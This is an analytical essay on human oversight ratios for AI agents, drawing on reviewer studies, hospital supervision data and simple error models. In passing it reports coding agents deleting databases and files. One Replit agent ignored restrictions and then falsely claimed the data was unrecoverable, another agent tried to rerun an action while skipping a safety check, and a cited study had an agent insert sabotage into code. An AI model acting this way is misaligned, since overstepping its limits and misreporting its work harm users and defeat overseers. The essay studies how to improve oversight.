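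The broader result is more secure. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A company that chooses an agent by its accuracy therefore learns little about how much supervision the agent needs. The highest score for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.711.

A target of 76 percent is also very low for medical work. When Chatrath and colleagues raised it to 85 percent, every system needed a person to review more than 90 percent of its answers. This is partly because they assumed that reviewers get one answer in ten wrong, which limits the combined accuracy of system and reviewer to 90 percent. Real reviewers could do worse, since the answers they receive are likely to be the harder ones and people miss some errors even when they look.

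### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks and get 20 wrong. Each flags 100 tasks as doubtful, and a person reviews only those. The first agent flags 16 of its errors and the second flags 4. To keep the example simple, the reviewer corrects every error in the tasks they check.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 100 | 100 |
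| Errors corrected | 16 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 16 |
| Reviews needed to let only 4 errors through | 100 | 775 |

Four times as many errors get through from the second agent, even though the error rate and the human effort are the same. Its flags still help, because 100 tasks picked at random would contain only about 2 errors. But to match the first agent's result, the reviewer would also have to check three-quarters of the 900 tasks that the second agent did not flag, for a total of 775.

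At five minutes each, reviews for the second agent would take about 65 hours, compared with a little over 8 for the first. If ten copies of an agent complete the 1,000 tasks in a day, one person can oversee ten copies of the first agent, but ten copies of the second would need about eight people, or roughly one person for every 1.3 copies.

The person reviewing the flagged tasks would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second agent was more reliable, because they would find 16 mistakes from the first and only 4 from the second. An attending who hears only about the problems that residents phone in could make the same mistake about a resident who rarely calls.

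The person can avoid this by also checking some unflagged work. If they reviewed 20 random unflagged tasks from each agent every day, they would expect to find about 4 errors from the first agent and 18 from the second over 50 days.

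## What is known about people overseeing AI agents

The example of the two agents assumed that a reviewer corrects every error in the work they check. Researchers have begun to test how well people do this, mostly with coding agents, because it is fairly easy to check whether a program does what it should. People miss many errors even when they oversee only one agent.

### Mistakes that pass the tests

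Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. For each task, the agent wrote a function, and the participant could then read it, try it on their own inputs, question the agent or rewrite the code. Before submitting the function, they had to get it through automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

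The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, and in two it contained a mistake that made the checks fail. In the other two it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the checks do not detect. For example, one function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

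Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39 percent.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in generic ways | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
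| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few of the misses were due to laziness, since people went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. Participants mostly had trouble choosing what to check. Many reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for.

They also usually didn't realize when they had missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of those tasks. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore do little to help a manager decide which reviews to repeat.

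Time spent was a better guide to whether participants had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers would catch more defects. But productivity figures can mislead, because at these speeds a reviewer who misses the defects finishes about ten tasks an hour, while one who fixes them finishes fewer than six.

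Skill seemed to help programmers fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 percent of them in the billing task and 8 percent in another. Real reviewers might do better, because participants had nothing at stake, and one said they would have checked a serious task more. Real reviewers might also do worse, because someone whose agent is right 98 times in 100 has little reason to check closely, while participants had more reason to be suspicious, since four of the six pieces of code were faulty.

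There is some evidence that people relax when an agent does well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

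With a perfect reviewer, 4 of the first agent's 20 errors got through, compared with 16 of the second's. If the reviewer catches only 39 percent of the errors they see, about 14 get through from the first agent and 18 from the second, so the first agent loses most of the advantage of asking for help at the right times. A flag that explains what might be wrong would presumably raise the reviewer's success rate, because the reviewer would know what to test.

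Even explicit warnings don't fully solve the problem. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. With a warning on the screen, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. Sabotage with a cover story is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so these figures are closer to a worst case.

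### Reading the record of an agent's work

Most agents keep a record of their actions, called a trace, which an overseer can read during the work or afterwards. The simplest difficulty is the trace's length. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an average adult speed of 238 words a minute.

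Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with a human reading speed of about 5. A person could read between a ninth and a sixth of what one agent writes if it never paused. Agents do pause to run programs and wait for websites, but people also read code more slowly than they read novels. Reading everything is barely feasible for a person supervising one agent and not feasible for a person supervising ten.

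*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of whether people can find errors in records of an agent's actions. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 at working out the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

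These results are for the person and agent together. The team did not report how the agent would have done alone, so we can't tell how many errors the people caught, only that many remained.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most with a summary organized around what the task required. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A tidy account of the process seems to have reassured them without helping them check the details.

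For the third study, the team built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. A company that measured only speed would have called the new display a success and perhaps given each person more agents to oversee.

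In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh found the reverse problem, a right answer reached by a wrong process. The laboratory was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

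In a hypothetical example, five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimeters a second, so their average speed is 10. An agent that measures only one fly would get the right average if it happened to pick the third, but would be off by 20 percent if it picked the fifth. A reviewer who saw only the right answer would approve the method, which could then give a wrong answer for the next set of flies.

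The scientists found the shortcut when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. For another task, the lead researcher relied on a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check took seconds but required knowing how flies walk. Participants in the coding experiment often failed to find this kind of targeted test.

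The fieldwork gives no error rates, and these scientists were reviewing agents as their research project. People with other work to do would probably look less closely.

### What developers do at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. Much of their oversight took place before the agent began, when they limited what it could do and agreed on a plan with it. They then watched some of the work and reviewed the result. The Pennsylvania intensive care unit also relied on planning in advance, since residents at night mostly carried out plans that the day team had made.

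The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but code with a silent defect can still pass its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is sensible if the shortcuts rarely fail, but interviews can't establish how often they do. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

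Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, also at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three agents at a time. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had given small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. Several found that an agent had asked for help and been left waiting because they had not noticed the request, even though they were present.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

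Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. In their account, an agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Over months, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. And if a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward outputs that are easy to approve.

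Approval fatigue is plausible given how many actions agents take. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of roughly 12 agent actions per user task. At that rate, someone with five agents that each complete four tasks an hour would face about 240 actions an hour, or one every 15 seconds, if every action needed approval.

The claim about lost skill goes back to at least 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators of a reliable system get little practice but must take over at the hardest moments. Doctors have a similar worry about intensivists who see few patients.

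Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as the work proceeds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues think tools will help but won't be enough on their own, and Grunde-McLaughlin's third study supports this, since the better display raised confidence without raising accuracy. The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules require oversight now.

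The evidence for long-term decline is weak. Much of it comes from people's own reports or from studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these studies followed the same overseers for months to see whether they caught fewer errors. The three works that Passi co-wrote also draw on one another, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

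Some evidence suggests that using agents does not quickly erode the ability to oversee them. In Dissanayake's experiment, heavier users missed no more defects than lighter users, although a sample of 36 could easily fail to reveal a moderate effect. Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28 percent of silent defects before the researchers showed them their results from the first three tasks and 51 percent afterward. They ran extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the actual risks. One participant said they now expected traps, which may explain part of the improvement.

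*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (November 2026) describes a person working alongside several AI agents on X-ray experiments. The lead agent made the most errors and caught many of its own. The person and the lead agent often caught about the same number of errors that others had made and missed. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

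The figures cover only errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many were missed. They do suggest that a human overseer is worth having when that person adds a check the agents may not have made, such as a scientist asking whether a result is physically possible. Asking an agent to review its own code adds very little.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organizations worried about decline plant known errors in agents' work and record how many each reviewer catches. A software company can do this every week, although hospitals can't do it to patients. The test would also measure the catch rate needed for any calculation of review coverage.

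### More agents per person

None of this shows what happens when one person oversees more agents. No published experiment appears to have assigned people different numbers of today's AI agents and counted the errors that got through. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue, a number it says will depend on the task. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents could overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene.

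The second half of Long and colleagues' study comes closest to such an experiment. Sixteen developers worked through two sets of six small programming jobs, with 20 minutes for each set. They used ParallelPilot, a dashboard that plans the work and shows which agents need attention, for one set and an ordinary coding assistant for the other.

| | Ordinary setup | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
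| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Developers who finished all six jobs | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The dashboard clearly helped people get more done. But the developers chose how many agents to run, so we can't use the results to compare two agents with three. The researchers also left code review out of the tasks to concentrate on coordination, and an extra agent needs very little supervision if nobody has to check its work.

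The last row is the most worrying because developers with the dashboard felt able to supervise 50% more agents, but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. If organizations let people choose how many agents they supervise, the number may reflect how easily people can keep track of the agents rather than how well they can correct them.

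*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 1,488 American workers and links heavy use or constant monitoring of AI to mental fatigue and more errors. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) says that 14 percent of those who used AI reported this fatigue, and that people with several tools or agents to oversee were most at risk. There also appears to be a threshold, since according to Fortune (2026), workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more.

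This finding doesn't justify a limit of three agents. It concerns tools rather than agents, and someone may use five tools because their job is unusually demanding. The workers also judged their own productivity, and the confident participants in Dissanayake's experiment show how wrong such judgments can be.

Researchers have varied how many vehicles or ships one person supervises. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 people supervised simulated vessels and had to take over when something went wrong. They performed worse when they had three vessels, when they had 20 seconds to act rather than 60, and when they had no software to help them decide. Both time limits are short, so the experiment tested quick reactions more than careful review.

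Researchers at Coventry University tested remote supervisors of automated vehicles, and Stewart Birrell, one of the researchers, concluded that having each person supervise five vehicles keeps operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. Supervisors with as few as three tended to take control when the vehicle didn't need them to. A person with too little to do may therefore also cause errors by interfering, as some residents complain that attendings do.

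*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites this research, along with studies of ships and robots, to support the claim that oversight gets worse when one operator monitors several machines under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. This is probably true in general, but the Coventry result suggests that the best number of machines per operator is not always the smallest.

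Neither study gives a number for AI agents. A supervisor can see when a car has stopped in the wrong place and respond, but an agent whose work has a hidden defect still reports that it has finished. One person can watch five cars on a screen because the job is mostly watching, whereas someone overseeing five coding agents has to understand five pieces of work.

A proper experiment would randomly assign people one, three or six agents, plant the same kinds of defects in each agent's work, and count how many got through. It would have to be much larger than the experiments so far. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 silent defects in all. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 39 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 430 for each number of agents, and more if some reviewers are much better than others.

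### Ratios in use

Organizations are choosing ratios without waiting for such an experiment. Microsoft proposed the "human-agent ratio" in 2025 as a measure for managers to track, but naming the ratio doesn't establish what it should be. Developers who run three agents at once settled on that number by trial and error, without counting the mistakes they missed. In Pan and colleagues' survey, which Wang and colleagues cite, 74 percent of deployed agent systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the work, so how well people do this matters a great deal.

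Waymo has about one assistant for every 43 cars, while the Coventry researchers recommend one supervisor for every five. The two ratios are compatible because Waymo's assistants answer requests, like an attending on call, whereas the Coventry supervisors watched continuously, like an attending on the ward. The Coventry ratio comes from a published experiment, but Waymo's depends on a rate of requests that the company has not disclosed.

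Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, which began in October 2026, thins its supervision in stages. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of products applied to the skin, without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review each decision after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

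This is close to how a hospital treats a new resident. At the 100th patient, physicians still review every case, but they do so after treatment instead of before it, so they can only correct mistakes, not prevent them. That is a small risk for an acne cream, but for a drug that could injure someone with the first dose, this change would be the most important of the three steps.

Whether 100 and 500 patients are enough depends on how rare a serious error has to be. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and errors occur independently.

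| | After 100 patients | After 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate consistent with finding no errors (95 percent confidence) | 3% | 0.6% |
| Chance of finding none if the AI errs once in 200 patients | 61% | 8% |
| The same, if physicians notice only half the errors | 78% | 29% |

An AI that makes a serious error once in 200 patients would more likely than not get through the first stage with no serious errors recorded. It would probably not get through both stages that way unless physicians missed many of its errors. That is a real possibility (last row), because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own decision before they see the machine's. If Utah's physicians did that for the first 100 patients, the state would learn how often they and the AI disagree, which it can't learn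 from an approval rate.

The weekly sample detects large changes well but rare mistakes poorly. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and notice every error, they will see about one error every ten weeks when the AI errs once in 200 patients, and about one a week if a software update raises the rate to one in 20. If Nolla replaced the model, it would make sense to start the three stages again.

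## How far hospital ratios carry over to AI agents

Companies have no experiment to guide them in choosing how many AI agents each person should supervise. They can at least work out how errors should grow as they add agents, and consider how much of the hospital evidence applies to AI.

### What one reviewer can catch

Suppose that a share e of tasks contains a serious error, a person reviews a share f of the tasks, and the person catches a share d of the errors in the tasks they review. The share of tasks with an error that gets through is:

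e × (1 − f × d)

The following figures are illustrative. Agents make a serious error in 2 percent of tasks, and each agent completes four tasks an hour. A reviewer can check 12 tasks an hour and catches 70 percent of the errors in them.

| Agents | Tasks per hour | Share reviewed | Tasks with an error that gets through | Such errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 100% | 0.6% | 0.07 |
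| 6 | 24 | 50% | 1.3% | 0.31 |
| 30 | 120 | 10% | 1.86% | 2.2 |

The rate of uncaught errors levels off because it can't exceed 2 percent, the rate at which the agents make errors, and with 30 agents it is already close. The total keeps rising as agents are added. With three or more agents, the reviewer catches about 0.17 errors an hour (12 × 2% × 70%), and each agent beyond the third makes another 0.08 errors an hour that the reviewer has no time to catch. Going from three agents to 30 therefore multiplies the work by 10 and the uncaught errors by 31.

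Going from six agents to 30 increases the number of errors that get through sevenfold, because there is five times the work and the error rate rises by 43 percent. A manager who tracks only the rate could misjudge this step, since a 43 percent rise may seem tolerable for that much more work.

The reviewer's skill also matters less as the number of agents grows. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39 percent of silent defects. If d is 39 percent, the rate with three agents doubles to 1.2 percent, but with 30 agents it rises only from 1.86 to 1.92 percent, because the reviewer sees so little of the work.

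### When the reviewer is overloaded

The example assumes that d stays the same however much the reviewer has to do. Reid and colleagues call reviewer overload "oversight saturation" and warn that scrutiny can weaken long before anything visibly fails.

A reviewer with 30 agents might try to check all 120 tasks an hour, spending 30 seconds on each instead of five minutes. They would have to notice at least 7 percent of the errors to catch as many as they would in 12 careful reviews. If they noticed only 5 percent, more errors would get through, even though every task would count as reviewed.

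Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. Software scored 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder, and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each further review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer was sent only 64 percent of the actions.

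Sending everything did worse because safe actions used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the result, since even the exhausted reviewer caught one dangerous action in five, so extra reviews of randomly chosen actions would have helped on average. In this simulation, more review can backfire only if the software can already identify, at least roughly, which actions are safe. Turan also assumed the pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so a company can't use the simulation to find its own reviewers' limit.

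### An economic model of team size

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) presents an economic model in which a designer chooses how many agents to put in a team and how strongly to reward them for the team's output. The designer sees only a noisy measure of that output and can't see how much each agent contributes. A supervisor, also an AI agent, can reduce the noise at a cost.

The variance of the noise is G(n)σ²/m. Here n is the number of agents, σ² is how hard the work is to measure, and m is how much monitoring the supervisor does. Ray assumes that G(n) grows faster than the team does, so that each added agent makes the team's output harder to measure than the last one did. If G(n) = An^γ, with γ greater than 1, the most profitable team size is:

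n* = (q ÷ (2γcσ√(Ark)))^(2/(γ−1))

In this formula, q is the value of a unit of output, c is the cost of an agent's effort, k is the cost of monitoring, and r is the agents' dislike of uncertain rewards, which Ray treats as a stand-in for a preference for safety. Since σ, r and k are all in the denominator, the best team is smaller when output is harder to measure, when the designer cares more about safety, or when supervision costs more. A better supervisor has a lower k and so can manage a larger team.

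How much the best team shrinks depends on γ. If the cost of monitoring doubles, the team shrinks by three-quarters when γ is 1.5, by half when it is 2, and by 29 percent when it is 3. Ray does not estimate γ from data, so the model shows that the best team gets smaller as monitoring costs rise, but it can't be used to calculate a safe number of agents.

Ray also finds that a stronger preference for safety reduces total monitoring, but the formulas imply that monitoring per agent stays the same because the team shrinks in the same proportion.

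Ray's model is weakest on safety. Its term r penalizes unpredictable rewards, so a team that did harm in a perfectly predictable way would count as safe. Ray acknowledges that the model leaves out ethical constraints and wider social effects. The model's most useful implication is that the ratio of agents to supervisors should vary with the task. A person can reasonably oversee more agents when a quick test shows whether the work is right than when only an expert can judge it.

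### Ratios above 1:4

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, the best hospital evidence on ratios, covers at most four operations per anesthesiologist, probably because Medicare's payment limit is also four (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

Extending those results to 30 agents would be guesswork. If we place the baseline group at 1.5 rooms and the most thinly supervised group at 3.5, a straight line through the two gives a rate of death or major complications of about 15 percent at 30 rooms. A curve that levels off as the rate in the review example does gives about 6 percent. The straight line fits the middle group better, but a range of one to four rooms is far too narrow to choose between them at 30. The slope is also uncertain, because anesthesiologists may have covered four rooms mainly when the patients were at low risk.

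Because of this gap, a company could not tell from the hospital data that it had reduced oversight too far. That is a reason to start with more oversight and measure errors before reducing it, but the gap is not evidence that larger ratios are dangerous.

### Colleagues and alarms that also catch errors

People other than the attending can also stop a resident's mistake. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced 334 medication errors in 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months. Physicians made 130 of these errors while ordering drugs. Nurses caught 55 of those in time, and pharmacists caught eight.

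Staff caught only two of the 126 errors made at the last step, giving patients their drugs, when nobody further along can notice a mistake. A companion paper on the same hospitals, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), likewise reports that staff caught 48 percent of errors at the ordering stage and none at the last stage.

Without the nurses and pharmacists, 130 ordering errors would have got past the ordering stage instead of 67, even at the same supervision ratio. These staff probably caught a smaller share of errors than the counts suggest, because some uncaught errors may never have been found. Still, error rates from hospitals with ratios of 1:2 or 1:4 also reflect their work, and the alarms that sound when a patient's oxygen falls. An agent that sends a payment directly is more like the nurse giving the drug than the physician ordering it, because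 no one else checks the action before it takes effect.

A reorganization can unintentionally remove the checks that colleagues make on each other's work. *The Role of Pharmacists in Minimizing the Risk Inherent in Unbundled Telehealth* raises this concern about an online clinic that separates prescribing from pharmacy. It cites emergency departments with handwritten prescriptions where pharmacists cut prescribing errors from 24.6 to 5.4 percent. Checks can also disappear when an agent takes over several steps of a process and the colleagues who used to handle the later steps no longer see the work. This is a reason to supervise agents more closely, unless automated tests and limits on what the agents can do replace those colleagues' checks.

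### Years of selection and training

Residents take years of exams and gain authority gradually, which makes their abilities easier to predict than an agent's. A doctor who can treat heart failure can surely message the right colleague, but one of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study could not do this. Hospital ratios are based on workers whose abilities are fairly even across tasks, so this difference is a reason to supervise an agent more closely when it starts a new kind of work.

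Testing can give a company more evidence about an agent than a hospital could get about a resident, because an agent can attempt thousands of trial tasks in a week. If careful reviewers find no serious error in 3,000 tasks, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1 percent. Thinner oversight would then be reasonable for that kind of task, as long as the trial tasks resemble the real ones.

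### Copies that make the same mistakes

Four residents usually make different mistakes, but 30 agents running on one model may all make the same one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this shared error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which every copy shares, and a part specific to that answer.

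The shared part made up 91 percent of the variation in errors. In statistical terms, two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at ρ = 0.906. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent workers that a team of N copies is worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For 30 copies, this comes to about 1.1. Averaging their answers reduced the error by only 1.7 percent in the typical case, whereas it would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent if the copies had shared no error. Three rounds of debate removed 93 percent of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged, so an overseer who took agreement among the agents as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled.

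These models were fairly small, and the questions were so hard that a single answer was within the right order of magnitude at most 34 percent of the time. Errors on ordinary office work may be less correlated. Using different models helps somewhat, but their errors still correlated at 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

Larger models show a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate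 models had more similar errors, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

Shared mistakes do help a reviewer in one way, because finding one can reveal the rest. Suppose a model makes the same error in all 40 tasks of one kind. If each task has a 10 percent chance of being reviewed and the reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors they see, any particular instance has only a 7 percent chance of being caught. But the reviewer has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 40, and can then go back and check the others.

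This is a reason to accept thinner review for recurring, reversible mistakes. It doesn't apply if the first instance does lasting damage, or if the reviewer has the same blind spot every time and so would miss the error in all 40 tasks. A company also should not count several copies of one model as several independent checks.

### Agents that do not tire

An agent's work should be no worse at 4 a.m. than at noon, so hospital regulators' concerns about long shifts are no reason to watch agents more closely at night. In this respect, agents need less oversight than residents do.

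But an agent can still perform poorly for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location after its own search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already looked at code containing that step. An early mistake can stay in the agent's working record and mislead it again.

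Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones, using 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of other multi-step tasks. Taking earlier errors into account modestly improved predictions in both sets of records. The team calls the analyses exploratory, partly because the labels for the coding errors were provisional. Some sessions may also have been harder than others, which would produce clusters of errors even if no error caused the next.

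Under either explanation, an agent that has just made an error deserves closer attention for the rest of that task, so giving every agent a fixed share of review wastes effort on the ones that are doing well.

### Speed and irreversible actions

An attending two minutes away can help a patient whose blood pressure is falling, but AI agents have reportedly done damage within seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a Cursor coding agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted more than 400 files a second. Yan and colleagues cite another case, in which a Replit agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover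 it.

A person on call is no protection against an accident that takes nine seconds, and a person watching the screen is little better. Even a ratio of 1:1 may be too thin for actions this fast if the person only watches. The agent has to stop and wait for approval before taking them, which means a person reviews every action in this small class.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, Anthropic found that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If each task involves about 12 actions, the 30 agents in the review example take 1,440 actions an hour, of which about 12 are irreversible. One person could approve all the irreversible actions but would have no time left to review anything else.

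Fast, irreversible actions are hard to recognize in advance. For example, the command to delete a file looks the same whether or not there is a backup, but without one the deletion can be disastrous. Speed and irreversibility are reasons to supervise some actions much more closely, but they are little help in choosing the right supervision ratio for the rest of the work.

### Supervisors who know less than the agent

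Hospital supervision assumes that the attending knows more than the resident, but it is increasingly common for an AI agent to know more than its supervisor. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the question of how less capable supervisors, human or machine, can oversee more capable systems.

When Kim and colleagues used one AI model's answers to grade other models, it marked down those more accurate than itself, because it scored their correct answers as wrong wherever its own were mistaken. A human reviewer can also wrongly reject correct work. In the review example, checking a task removes a serious error 1.4 percent of the time (2% × 70%). If the reviewer also spoils one in 50 of the tasks the agent got right, checking adds an error about 2 percent of the time, so the reviews do more harm than good.

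This is a reason for thinner oversight when the person can only compare the agent's judgment with their own, but a weaker one when they can test the result. For example, someone who could not have written a program can still run it and check whether its total is right.

### Who answers for the work

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the directing anesthesiologist alone to document in each patient's record that they examined the patient and were present for the most demanding parts of the anesthesia care. An anesthesiologist who signs for work they did not do risks their career, as does a resident or nurse who hides a mistake. An AI agent has no license to lose, so its overseer may be the only one involved in the task with something personal at stake.

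An overseer of 30 agents who had to sign for each task they had personally checked could sign for only one in ten. So personal accountability is a reason for closer oversight, or at least for an accurate record of which work nobody checked. How much accountability affects safety is unclear, because none of the hospital studies separated its effect from that of supervision.

### Models that change within months

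The anesthesia study covered almost eight years and appeared nearly five years after the last operation it included. Anesthesia staff had not changed enough by then to make the results useless. An AI model may be in use for only a few months, so the results of a study that slow could come out after the model had been replaced.

Agents produce data much faster than hospitals do, but people still have to check it. If serious errors were as common as bad outcomes in the anesthesia study, detecting a rise as large as the one in that study would take about 34,000 tasks, half at each supervision ratio. Thirty agents could complete those tasks in 35 eight-hour days. One person checking 12 tasks an hour would need about 350 days, and the company might have changed models more than once by then.

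A company therefore can't wait for a settled ratio. This is another reason to supervise agents more closely after each model change, and to measure errors continuously with a small sample, since a large study could be out of date by the time it ends.

### AI systems that do part of the checking

Other AI systems can review far more of the work than people can. Anthropic describes a system that examines some of its coding agent's actions before they run. In one case, the system blocked the agent when it tried to rerun an action that had failed a safety check, this time with an instruction to skip the check. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own tests the system missed 17 percent of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary ones. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review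 where the stakes are high.

If a checker this good caught 83 percent of all serious errors before the person saw the work, the error rate with 30 agents would fall from 1.86 to 0.32 percent. This is lower than the 0.6 percent the person achieved without a checker when supervising three agents.

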